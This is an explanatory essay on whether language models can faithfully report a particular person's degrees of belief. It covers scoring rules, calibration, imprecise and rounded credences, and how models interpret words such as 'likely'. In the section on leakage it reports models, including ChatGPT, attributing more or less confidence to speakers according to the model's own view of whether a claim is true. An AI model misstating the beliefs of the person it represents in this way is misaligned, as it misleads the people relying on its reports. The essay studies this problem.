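# Can a language model faithfully represent a specific person's probabilistic beliefs?

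## What does it mean to represent someone's degrees of belief?

People hold most of their beliefs in degrees. Someone may be sure of their own address, fairly confident that a friend will arrive on time and doubtful that a parcel will come today. Philosophers and statisticians call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. A person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*.

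A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use these models to draft emails, and researchers have tried using them as stand-ins for survey respondents and debate participants. Can a model learn a particular person's degrees of belief from their writing, speech and answers to questions, and then state them as that person would? This question is separate from whether the person's beliefs are true and from what the model itself would estimate.

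Suppose Ana is helping to run a street fair on Saturday. The other organisers meet on Thursday to decide whether to rent a tent. Ana can't come, so a colleague asks Ana's AI assistant how likely she thinks rain is. The assistant has her messages and her notes from earlier fairs. It can also look up the weather forecast, but the colleague asked for Ana's estimate, which may differ from the forecast.

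### Principals, personas and digital twins

In law, the person an agent acts for is called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) traces AI agents back to this old arrangement, in which people delegate because they lack a skill or because delegating is more efficient. Ana is the principal here, and she has delegated the job of speaking for her.

At least one public website already works this way. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a platform where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views and joins online deliberations while the user is away. The agent looks through the open debates on a schedule the user sets, picks those its memory seems to cover and posts a short opinion in the user's name. The user can edit or withdraw the opinion later, and a weekly email flags the post most likely to misrepresent them. At the time of writing, the platform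 had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The opinions are in prose, without probabilities, but the agent has the same duty as Ana's assistant.

Researchers usually set up such a stand-in by giving the model a persona, a description of the person that can range from a line of demographics to a long interview transcript. When the description comes from detailed data about one real person, they often call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would, and says that no set of inputs captures a person completely.

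### What the number means

One way to define a credence is by betting. Under a simple principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a person whose credence in rain is 0.70 can accept any price up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Betting doesn't always reveal a credence, since someone who hates gambling may turn down a cheap ticket on something they firmly believe. Another reading treats a credence as the person's estimate of a statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. On either reading, Ana can have a credence without ever having put it into words, and she may not give quite the same number each time she is asked.

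The second reading leads directly to a way of grading credences. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts, and in its common modern form the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at exactly double.)

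Suppose Ana's credence in rain on Saturday is 0.70, and the model acting for her gives 0.90. If it rains, the model's forecast is more accurate than Ana's, with a squared error of (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 against her (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the model's forecast is less accurate, with a squared error of 0.81 against her 0.49. In both cases, the model misstates Ana's credence by 0.20.

Brier's worry was that forecasters would "hedge", writing down whatever suited the grading scheme instead of what they thought. His score removes the incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster expects the best score by stating their real credence, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Let c be the real credence and p the stated one. Then the score the forecaster expects is

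c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p²
= (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term doesn't contain p, so the total is smallest when p equals c. For Ana, with c = 0.70, stating 0.70 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 0.90 gives 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the model's 0.20 error in stating her belief.

A proper scoring rule gives Ana a reason to report her credence honestly, which matters because anyone checking the model would compare it with her report. But if developers train the model to minimise its Brier score on the weather, they reward it for its own best estimate of rain, regardless of what Ana believes. To reward it for representing her, they have to score it against her credence instead of the outcome.

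In their tests for *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) treat the person in a conversation as a forecaster with their own probability for an event. They ask a language model to estimate that probability, and they distinguish both numbers from the event's actual chance. If Ana gave rain a probability of 0.70, the model estimated her probability as 0.90, and the actual chance of rain were 0.85, Ana's forecast would be 0.15 too low and the model's estimate of her forecast would be 0.20 too high.

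The model's own estimate is the easiest of these numbers to obtain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers what a model in effect believes about a case from many of its responses, then checks how much of that a single question about the probability recovers. For the best models, the single answer gives over 90% of the predictive performance. An assistant can therefore readily offer an informative number, but that number represents Ana's belief only if she happens to agree with it.

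How much a misstatement of 0.20 matters depends on how the organisers use the number. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a clone, which responds as the person would in every situation, from a representative, whose participation only has to lead to equivalent outcomes on average. If the organisers rent the tent whenever Ana's credence is above 0.5, they rent it at both 0.70 and 0.90, so the model is an adequate representative. If the cut-off is 0.8, it isn't, because they would rent the tent only at 0.90. Jarrett and colleagues score a representative by its worst case over the decision procedures considered, and if those include every possible cut-off, the model has to report exactly 0.70. An assistant can rarely foresee how its listeners will use a number, which is a good reason to require it to report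 the number accurately.

### Three things people call "calibrated"

Calibration in the traditional sense compares Ana's forecasts with the weather and doesn't involve a model. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they give a 30% probability happen in the long run. One Saturday can't establish this. Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. Brier's paper lists ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten and scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The real forecasts distinguished wet occasions from dry ones better and scored 0.19.

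People also call a model calibrated when its figure matches what humans think. In this sense, an assistant that correctly gives 0.70 for Ana is calibrated to Ana, even if her weather forecasts are poor. The clearest case concerns crowds, where a test based on right answers can give a worse score to a more faithful account of what people think. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Suppose 60 of them pick one label and 40 pick others. A program that puts 0.60 on the popular label describes the crowd exactly. But the standard test counts the majority label as the right answer, so it rates the program as badly underconfident, because its top choice is right every time and its confidence is only 0.60. When Baan and colleagues used the recorded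 votes themselves as the predictions, the calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary trained model that described the crowd much less well.

It is clearer to keep "calibration" for Dawid's meaning and to call the match between the model's figure and the person's credence faithfulness.

Calibration can also describe the model's uncertainty about the person. Suppose the assistant puts Ana's credence between 0.60 and 0.80 and attaches 75% confidence to that range. Dawid also defines calibration for ranges. A forecaster's 75% ranges are well calibrated if they contain the actual value 75% of the time. Here the actual value is the credence the principal reports, and measuring how often the ranges contain it requires many principals and many questions.

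*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) shows why anyone would want this. A crowd worker's digital twin fills in survey answers on a 7-point scale, but only when the model assigns its chosen number a probability above 75%. Otherwise the question goes to the worker. The twin answered 51.1% of questions, and its answers differed from the worker's own by 0.97 points on average, which the paper describes as a high degree of accuracy. But the twin was probably exactly right less often than its confidence implied. If three quarters of its answers had matched the worker's exactly, the rest would have had to miss by nearly four points on average.

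### Two ways to arrive at 50%

Ana may think rain and no rain equally likely. Then her credence is 0.50, and an assistant that gives 0.50 has her right.

Now suppose Ana has a firm view but the assistant can't tell what it is. She has written "I know exactly what Saturday is going to be like", and everything else in her messages fits a credence of 0.10 and one of 0.90 equally well. If the two are equally likely and the assistant must give the single number that minimises expected squared error, it will again give 0.50. That number is off by 0.40 either way, and the organisers will think Ana is unsure when she has made up her mind.

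If the assistant doesn't know what Ana believes, it can find out by asking her one short question, but if she really is at 50%, asking her again gains nothing. So a representative needs to express how far off its estimate may be, as well as the estimate itself. Ordinary forecasting gives little practice in this, because the distinction doesn't change the forecast for a single event. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should simply say 50%.

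A group can be split 50/50 even when none of its members are unsure. For example, half the organisers might be certain of rain and the other half certain of sunshine. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) uses "calibration" for another comparison, between how divided a human panel is and how divided a model's answers are over repeated runs. The panel's division measures disagreement among its members, not how confident any one of them is.

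### Matching the average, the spread and the person

Most research on simulated people has studied groups, and a model can do well on a group while getting its members wrong. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows how this can happen by splitting each person's answer to a question into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. If the organisers' average credence in rain is 0.40, Ana's 0.70 is the item mean plus a deviation of 0.30.

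A model can match the item mean, the spread of answers around that mean, or each person's own deviation from it. Only the last kind of match represents Ana. The invented numbers below show how a model can achieve one kind of match without another.

| Organiser | Own credence in rain | Model A: the average for everyone | Model B: right spread, wrong people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
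| Ben | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Chloe | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Dan | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average miss per person | | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Model B is the true column with the names shuffled, so its average and spread are exactly right. It describes the group better than Model A does, but it is twice as bad at describing any particular organiser.

Something similar happens with real models: fine-tuning, or further training, can make a simulated population more realistic overall while making its members less like the people they represent. In one large collection of survey experiments, Ahn and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning on people's earlier answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the share of the variation in deviations that it captured through people's stable, question-by-question differences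 fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points.

Few studies test whether a model predicts a particular person's answers better than a prediction that is the same for everyone. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only the average answer to each question, 11 checked the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. All six averaged their errors or agreement in a way that lets a same-for-everyone prediction score well, and none reported the score such a prediction would get. Some papers set a looser goal than matching the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* considers a digital twin close enough if a similar person could have behaved that way and the aggregate results are similar. That may be enough for market research, but Ana could reasonably complain if her assistant gave the organisers a similar person's view instead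 of hers.

Low and colleagues found a symptom of the problem on their platform. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user to draw on. One check is to remove the personal material and see whether the answers get worse. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) did this with personality questionnaires, comparing the answers a model gave after reading someone's social media posts with those it gave after reading nothing. The posts did not consistently help. The models did best on people near the middle of the scale, for whom an answer close to the average is nearly right.

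## Does a person have a definite probability to represent?

Suppose Ana says she is 70% sure it will rain on Saturday. We could check that figure by offering her bets, paying her according to the accuracy of her forecast, or asking her again on Friday. These methods can give different numbers, and then it's unclear which one a language model representing her beliefs should reproduce. She may not have a precise probability at all.

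### Bets, scores and plain questions

The betting approach dates from the 1920s. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which an investigator can measure by finding out which bets a person will accept. But whether someone accepts a bet for money can also depend on things other than belief, such as when they would most need the money. If rain would ruin $100 worth of Ana's cakes, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is also insurance, and she might pay $80 for it while thinking rain 70% likely.

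Ramsey's method deals with this by first measuring how much the person values different outcomes. It needs a statement whose truth the person doesn't care about and to which they give a credence of one half. A coin toss will do, if Ana doesn't mind whether heads or tails wins her the better prize. Her choices among gambles on the coin show how far apart she places other outcomes in value. The investigator then looks for an outcome A that she finds exactly as attractive as a gamble giving her B if it rains and C if it doesn't. Writing A, B and C for the value she puts on each, her credence in rain is

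(A − C) / (B − C).

If she values C at 0, A at 7 and B at 10, her credence is 0.70. The cakes no longer distort the result, because the value of B already includes their loss.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, gave a definition that Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability* describes as analogous to Ramsey's. In *La prévision* (1937), he had the person name a price for a ticket on the event and then buy or sell at that price, whichever the other party chose. Ana might have to overpay if she names too high a price, or sell for too little if she names too low a one, so she does best to name her credence. This assumes that she has exactly one such price.

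Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, need no second bettor, but they depend on Ana wanting the best expected score. Suppose someone pays her $100 minus $100 times her squared error. If she is averse to risk, she may prefer to state a probability closer to 0.5 to avoid a very low payment. In a common textbook model, a risk-averse person values money by its square root. If Ana fits this model and we ignore her other wealth, her best answer when her credence is 0.70 is about 0.65.

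A plain question avoids both distortions, but it gives Ana no reward for thinking hard and assumes she can put her belief into a number. Economists traditionally preferred to infer beliefs from choices. *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2019) points out that many combinations of beliefs, wishes and available options can explain the same choice. Ana might vote against the tent because she thinks rain is unlikely, or because she dislikes how tents look.

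Choices can also be erratic. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, told people there was a three in four chance that candidate A was better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four different offices. Someone acting on those odds would pick A every time, but 45% of respondents didn't. Across eight versions of the experiment, an average of 50.5% didn't. The votes were hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money. But a single choice is weak evidence of someone's credence if people choose this way even when the experimenter has just told them the odds.

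Ramsey changed his view of what the number describes. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological reading with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On the psychological reading, Ana's 0.70 is a fact about her mind that helps to cause her choices. On the later reading, it belongs to a theory we use to make sense of her choices taken together, so there may be no number to find if those choices don't fit together.

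The best target for Ana's assistant is the answer she would give to a plain question after some thought, because that is what the colleague asked for. Bets and scores are useful for checking whether she means it.

### When the numbers don't add up

Ramsey also argued that a person's credences must obey the rules of probability, because otherwise someone can make a "book" against that person, a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. Suppose Ana gives rain a probability of 0.70 and, in a different conversation, gives no rain 0.45, so that the two add up to 1.15 instead of 1. If she is willing to pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $45 for one worth $100 if it doesn't, someone can sell her both for $115, and she gets back only $100 whether or not it rains.

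Her assistant now has at least four candidates for her credence in rain:

| Credence in rain | How the assistant gets it |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | Ana's answer to the question about rain |
| 0.55 | 1 minus her answer about no rain |
| 0.61 | Shrink both answers in proportion until they add up to 1 |
| 0.625 | Take 0.075 off each answer |

There is a mathematical argument for 0.625. If we grade Ana's two answers together with the Brier score, where lower is better, her original pair gets 0.293 if it rains and 0.793 if it doesn't. The repaired pair, 0.625 and 0.375, gets 0.281 and 0.781, which is better in either case.

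But Ana never said 0.625, and she might not accept it. The assistant should give 0.70, her answer to the question the colleague is asking, and add that she also put the chance of no rain at 0.45. That second answer matters if the organisers rent the tent only above 0.60, since it implies a credence in rain of 0.55. (Whether a representative should ever correct its principal's errors is a separate matter.)

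It's also possible that Ana hasn't made a mistake. Perhaps she meant that the chance of rain is *at most* 0.70 and the chance of no rain is *at most* 0.45. Her answers are then consistent, and they put the chance of rain between 0.55 and 0.70.

### Beliefs that are ranges

Several philosophers and statisticians, including Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, have developed theories in which a person's belief is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Such a belief is usually called an imprecise credence. For example, Ana might pay up to $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, sell the ticket for $70 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

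De Finetti's procedure would still require Ana to name a price, perhaps $62. We can test whether that number means anything by offering her the ticket for slightly less. If she was indifferent at exactly $62, she should be keen to buy at $61. If she still has no preference at $61, or at $58, no single credence describes her attitude. A defender of precise credences can reply that the organisers will either rent a tent or not, and that whatever Ana votes for will be consistent with some credence. That's true, but her vote will also be consistent with many other credences.

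Most of this theory concerns how people *should* reason, as Giustinelli and colleagues note, but a representative has to describe how someone does reason. Giustinelli and colleagues studied this with a set of questions in the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a large US survey of people aged 50 and over. Interviewers asked people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. If someone gave a single number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or rounded. People who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range.

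Of 1,255 respondents, 49.2% ended up with a single number and 46.5% with imprecise beliefs. The median range was 20 points wide, and about a tenth of the ranges spanned 80 points or more. More educated people were more likely to hold imprecise beliefs, so the ranges don't simply reflect trouble with numbers. Quite a few respondents gave a range that excluded their first answer. An assistant that had faithfully learned that first answer would report a number the person rejected a minute later.

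The exact share is uncertain. Some people may have given a range because the follow-up question told them they could if they were unsure, and because earlier questions had introduced the format. On the other hand, about a third of respondents called their first number exact, so the interviewers never offered them a range.

### Rounding and "fifty-fifty"

Even people with precise beliefs often round them. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) analysed answers to the Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014. One question asked for the chance of living to at least 75. Of more than 56,000 responses, 22% were 50, 20% were 0 or 100, and 39% were other multiples of ten. Only 1.4% were not multiples of five.

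About half of the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the reverse. These habits were fairly stable, so Giustinelli and colleagues use them to convert each answer into a range. For example, if someone answers four questions about their finances with 5, 85, 30 and 60, the method classes them as rounding to the nearest five near the ends and to the nearest ten in the middle. If Ana rounds the same way, her 70% could mean anything from 65% to 75%. If an assistant gives 0.68 for her, that isn't clearly an error, but 0.90 would be.

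Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, suggested that some people round to keep the conversation simple and others to convey that they have only partial knowledge. Responses to the dementia questions included both kinds of rounding. About 30% of people who settled on a single number had rounded it at first, and many others had used a round number to stand for a range.

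An answer of 50% can also mean "I have no idea". *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) examines surveys in which suspiciously many people gave 50 as the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The excess vanished when respondents had a scale with explicit options instead of an open question. The paper concludes that the open question led some people to answer with the phrase "fifty-fifty" without meaning a probability of one half. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports that a visual scale also reduced answers of 50% in a survey of the Dutch population, especially among people less comfortable with numbers.

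Not every 50% should be read this way. In an earlier study, *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People chose "don't know" more often for 50% than for other answers. But in the dementia survey, 47.6% of those who first said 50% held imprecise beliefs, almost the same as the 46.5% overall, and their ranges were no wider than other people's. More than a quarter said their 50% was exact. The two surveys asked about different events and used different follow-up questions, which may explain the disagreement. An assistant can't tell from the number alone which kind of answer Ana has given, so it needs her explanation or something else she has said about the weather.

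### Answers that people build on the spot

A person who has a range in mind, or who rounds their answer, still has a belief before anyone asks. Some opinion researchers doubt even that. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have conflicting considerations on most political issues and answer a survey question by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Considerations they have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind.

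People often change their answers to the same survey question. In US interviews six months apart in 1980, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times to questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services. About 30% would have done so by chance. In a 1987 study, interviewers asked people policy questions in May and again in June, and had them talk about what the questions brought to mind. One teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, roughly 75% showed some sign of conflict on each issue.

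If probability estimates work the same way, Ana's will depend on whether she has just remembered last year's flooded cake stall or this morning's blue sky. Zaller and Feldman studied policy preferences, so this is a conjecture, but people plausibly form both kinds of answer from whatever they can recall.

People who change their answers may still have a stable underlying belief, however. Jenke and King asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. On average across 53 surveys, 23% changed their answer. The researchers then put the same lead-in question before the repeated question both times, so that the same considerations would be fresh, and this made almost no difference. This is evidence that the preceding question doesn't cause much of the instability. It's weaker evidence against Zaller and Feldman's whole theory, because people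 may still happen to remember different things after the same lead-in.

Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people turn beliefs into choices. In one model they discuss, a person picks an option with a probability equal to their belief in it. Suppose Ana's credence in rain stays at 0.70 and someone repeatedly asks her to say "rain" or "no rain". She would say "rain" 70% of the time, so any two of her answers would differ with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42, even though her credence never changed.

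Zaller later qualified the theory too, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*. He stands by the core of the model but says his book on it understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to articulate when a survey prompts them. So an assistant shouldn't conclude that Ana has no view just because she stumbles over the question. It also shouldn't treat one recorded answer as final. Suchecki and Florès (2026), who test simulated respondents against real people's survey answers in *Answering the persona, not the person*, describe such an answer as "one noisy observation" of the person's attitude. Researchers can measure how much of it would repeat if the person were asked again, and that amount limits how well any model can do.

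### What a faithful report looks like

An assistant can still get a vague belief wrong. If Ana's credence in rain runs from 0.55 to 0.70, a report of 0.62 makes her sound more precise than she is, but a report of 0.20 is false. She may be sure that rain is more likely than a wind strong enough to close the fair, and an assistant that says the opposite misrepresents her even if she has no number for either. She may also be ready to buy the $100 rain ticket at $50 and sure to refuse it at $75. Anyone can check an assistant's report on these points by asking her.

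The width of the range can be wrong as well. A report of "somewhere between 0% and 100%" can't be false, but it hides that Ana leans towards rain. A range also replaces one suspiciously precise number with two, and Ana probably has no exact lower limit of 0.55 either. In the dementia survey, 61% of the people who moved from a single number to a range gave one exactly 10 or 20 points wide, which suggests that they rounded their ranges too. It seems best for the assistant to say "roughly 55% to 70%" without specifying the limits any further.

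If Ana has a precise credence and the assistant has only narrowed it to a range, it should instead say, "Ana has a definite figure in mind, probably between 55% and 70%."

If Ana's answer varies from day to day, a distribution gives the organisers more information than a range. The assistant might report that she said 60% on three mornings, 70% on five and 80% on two. Asking a model the same question ten times is a doubtful substitute for asking Ana on ten mornings. When Suchecki and Florès reran a model with the same personas, the variation in its answers was only 12% of the variation in real people's answers that the personas couldn't explain.

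Sometimes the assistant should report that Ana has no settled view. If she says "fifty-fifty" and explains that she hasn't thought about it, the assistant should pass on the explanation and leave out the number. Otherwise the organisers may average her 0.50 with everyone else's estimates, as if she had weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

A range can also leave the organisers' decision open. Suppose they will rent the tent only if the probability is above 0.60. Ana's range of 0.55 to 0.70 falls on both sides of that threshold, so an assistant that reports 0.62 counts her in favour of renting even though her range doesn't support either choice.

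## Can a model infer how sure someone is from what they write and say?

Ana's assistant could search all her messages and not find a single probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people convey doubt, and reports that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners tend to prefer numbers. In Ana's case, the colleague wants a figure for rain, but Ana has written only that rain is "likely". Psychologists call a word or phrase like this a verbal probability expression, and the assistant has to work out what Ana means by it.

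### What "likely" means

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). When a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

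Later research found that people largely agree on how to rank these expressions but attach quite different numbers to the same one. They disagree most about "possible". According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

How people interpret a probability word also depends on the event it describes. Wallsten and colleagues (1986) found that people read the same expression as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Other researchers found a similar effect for severity. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor warned of deafness than when a doctor warned of insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

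### From the word back to the belief

The assistant can infer Ana's credence from her word using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change the probabilities of its possible explanations. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the assistant initially considers these equally probable. For each credence, it needs the chance that Ana would say "likely". Say those chances are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The chance is lower at 0.9 than at 0.7 because at 0.9 she would often say "almost certain" instead.

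With equal starting probabilities, the rule only requires dividing each chance by their total, which is 1.1. A credence of 0.7 now has a probability of 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. The assistant's best single estimate is the average of the three credences, weighted by their new probabilities:

(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) / 1.1 ≈ 0.72.

Suppose Ben had sent the same message. He saves "likely" for things he is nearly sure of, so his chances of using it are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8.

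| Credence in rain | Chance Ana says "likely" | Probability once she has | Chance Ben says "likely" | Probability once he has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Best estimate | | 0.72 | | 0.82 |

The same word gives estimates ten points apart. If the organisers rent the tent only if the probability is above 0.80, only Ben's message supports renting it. An assistant that doesn't know which of these vocabularies the person it represents uses, and considers them equally likely, would estimate 0.77, which is wrong for both Ana and Ben.

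To learn what probabilities Ana's words stand for, the assistant needs examples of her giving both a word and a number for the same belief, such as "likely, maybe 70%". If there are too few, it can ask her what she means by half a dozen common expressions.

### Do models read the words as people do?

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people to assign probabilities to 14 expressions of uncertainty. Each participant read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and gave the probability from the speaker's point of view, in steps of five percentage points. The statements were about things participants couldn't check, such as whether somebody's boss has two pets, so that their own knowledge wouldn't affect their answers. Ten language models then did the same task.

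Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given exactly that number for that expression. Always choosing the most popular number would score 27.6%, so even the best fixed mapping from expressions to numbers would match a randomly chosen person's answer only about a quarter of the time. Participants averaged 17.6%. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than participants did, and the best, Google's Gemini, scored 25.4%.

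A model can beat individual people on this test because the test rewards the typical reading of a word. That reading is useful for interpreting a message from a stranger, but applying it to Ana repeats the problem of the model that gives everyone the group's average. A participant's average number for an expression was about nine points away from the group's, though part of that difference must be noise, since each person judged each expression only twice. The experiment measured how people interpret other people's words, but Ana's own use of "likely" could be more or less unusual than her reading of it.

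### When the model's opinion leaks in

Belem and colleagues also used true and false statements taken from trivia questions. If a speaker says it is "probable" that Lima is the capital of Peru, a model should infer the same confidence as it would if the speaker had named the wrong city. But the six best models' estimates of the speaker's confidence were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. On 400 further statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap, ranging from 5.9 to 17.3 points.

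The model's own view of the statement influenced its estimate of how sure the speaker was. The effect was largest when the word was vaguest, with a gap of 49.5 points for "possible" compared with an average of 5.7 for "uncertain".

Leakage can affect prose too. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two near-identical passages in which scientists thought something "probable", and asked for headlines. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but when the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". As reports of what the scientists believed, the two headlines should have been equally confident, even though many readers will prefer caution in the second because the claim is false.

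Some influence from the facts is reasonable, because people's beliefs are usually related to the evidence. Suppose the forecast is bad and the assistant knows that Ana has seen it. It might then start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three credences, instead of treating them as equally likely. After she says "likely", its estimate would be 0.76 instead of 0.72. This is a sound inference about Ana, but if the forecast came out an hour after her message, the same adjustment would attribute to her a belief based on information she didn't have. Belem and colleagues' test can't fully separate these two cases, since a speaker in a trivia question might know the answer. However, the people in the study faced the same ambiguity and adjusted much less.

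### Have newer models fixed this?

The models in that experiment are several generations old. Two studies from 2026 cover newer models or more expressions, but neither repeats the comparison between true and false statements.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. They asked each model ten times, without mentioning a speaker or a statement, and compared the answers with averages that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz had pooled from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions as people do and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, they tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest difference was again for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37%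 for people.

Petridis and colleagues also added up the numbers given to opposite terms. If "likely" and "unlikely" were mirror images, their numbers would total 100, but the total is 15 points short for people and about 4 points short for the models. By the human averages, then, someone who says "dry weather is unlikely" conveys a probability of rain 15 points higher than someone who says "rain is likely". The models treat the two sentences as nearly equivalent, so an assistant built on them would miss most of this difference.

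Another of their tests applies to any assistant that stores a belief in one form and reports it in another. Each model converted a number into a word, then, in a separate query, converted its own word back into a number. On average, the final number was off by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Answering "50" every time would have been off by 25. The best models are consistent enough for many purposes, but the assistant can avoid even their errors by keeping Ana's original wording.

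In the second study, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled human ratings for 115 expressions. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 hedge their own answers to questions, then checked whether the human ratings of those hedges predicted which answers were right. The ratings did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on school maths problems.

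Duan and colleagues then fitted a new dictionary for each model, giving expressions the values that best predicted whether the model was right. Their method also pulls expressions with similar meanings towards similar values, so data on common phrases helps set the values of rare ones. Someone could build Ana's dictionary in much the same way, but would have to fit it to her reported credences instead of to outcomes.

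*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that the hedges a model uses to express its own confidence don't consistently keep the same meaning from task to task. If an assistant describes Ana as "fairly confident" in two conversations, the phrase may therefore indicate a different level of confidence in each.

There is more direct but mixed evidence on leakage from tests of whether models can keep someone else's belief separate from information they have been given. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) used a task in which someone moves an object without the story's main character knowing. People who know the object's new location tend to let that knowledge influence their guess about where the character will look. GPT-5 showed no such bias and assigned a probability near 100% to the answer that matched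 the character's belief. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reasoned less well.

Models have also had trouble when the belief belongs to the person using them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. Its leaderboard reports 80.7% accuracy on questions about a third person's beliefs but only 54.4% on questions about beliefs stated in the first person. A later version covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, according to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models failed to reliably acknowledge users' incorrect beliefs. Ana's assistant has to handle both first-person and third-person beliefs, since she tells it "I think it'll rain" and it tells others "Ana thinks it'll rain".

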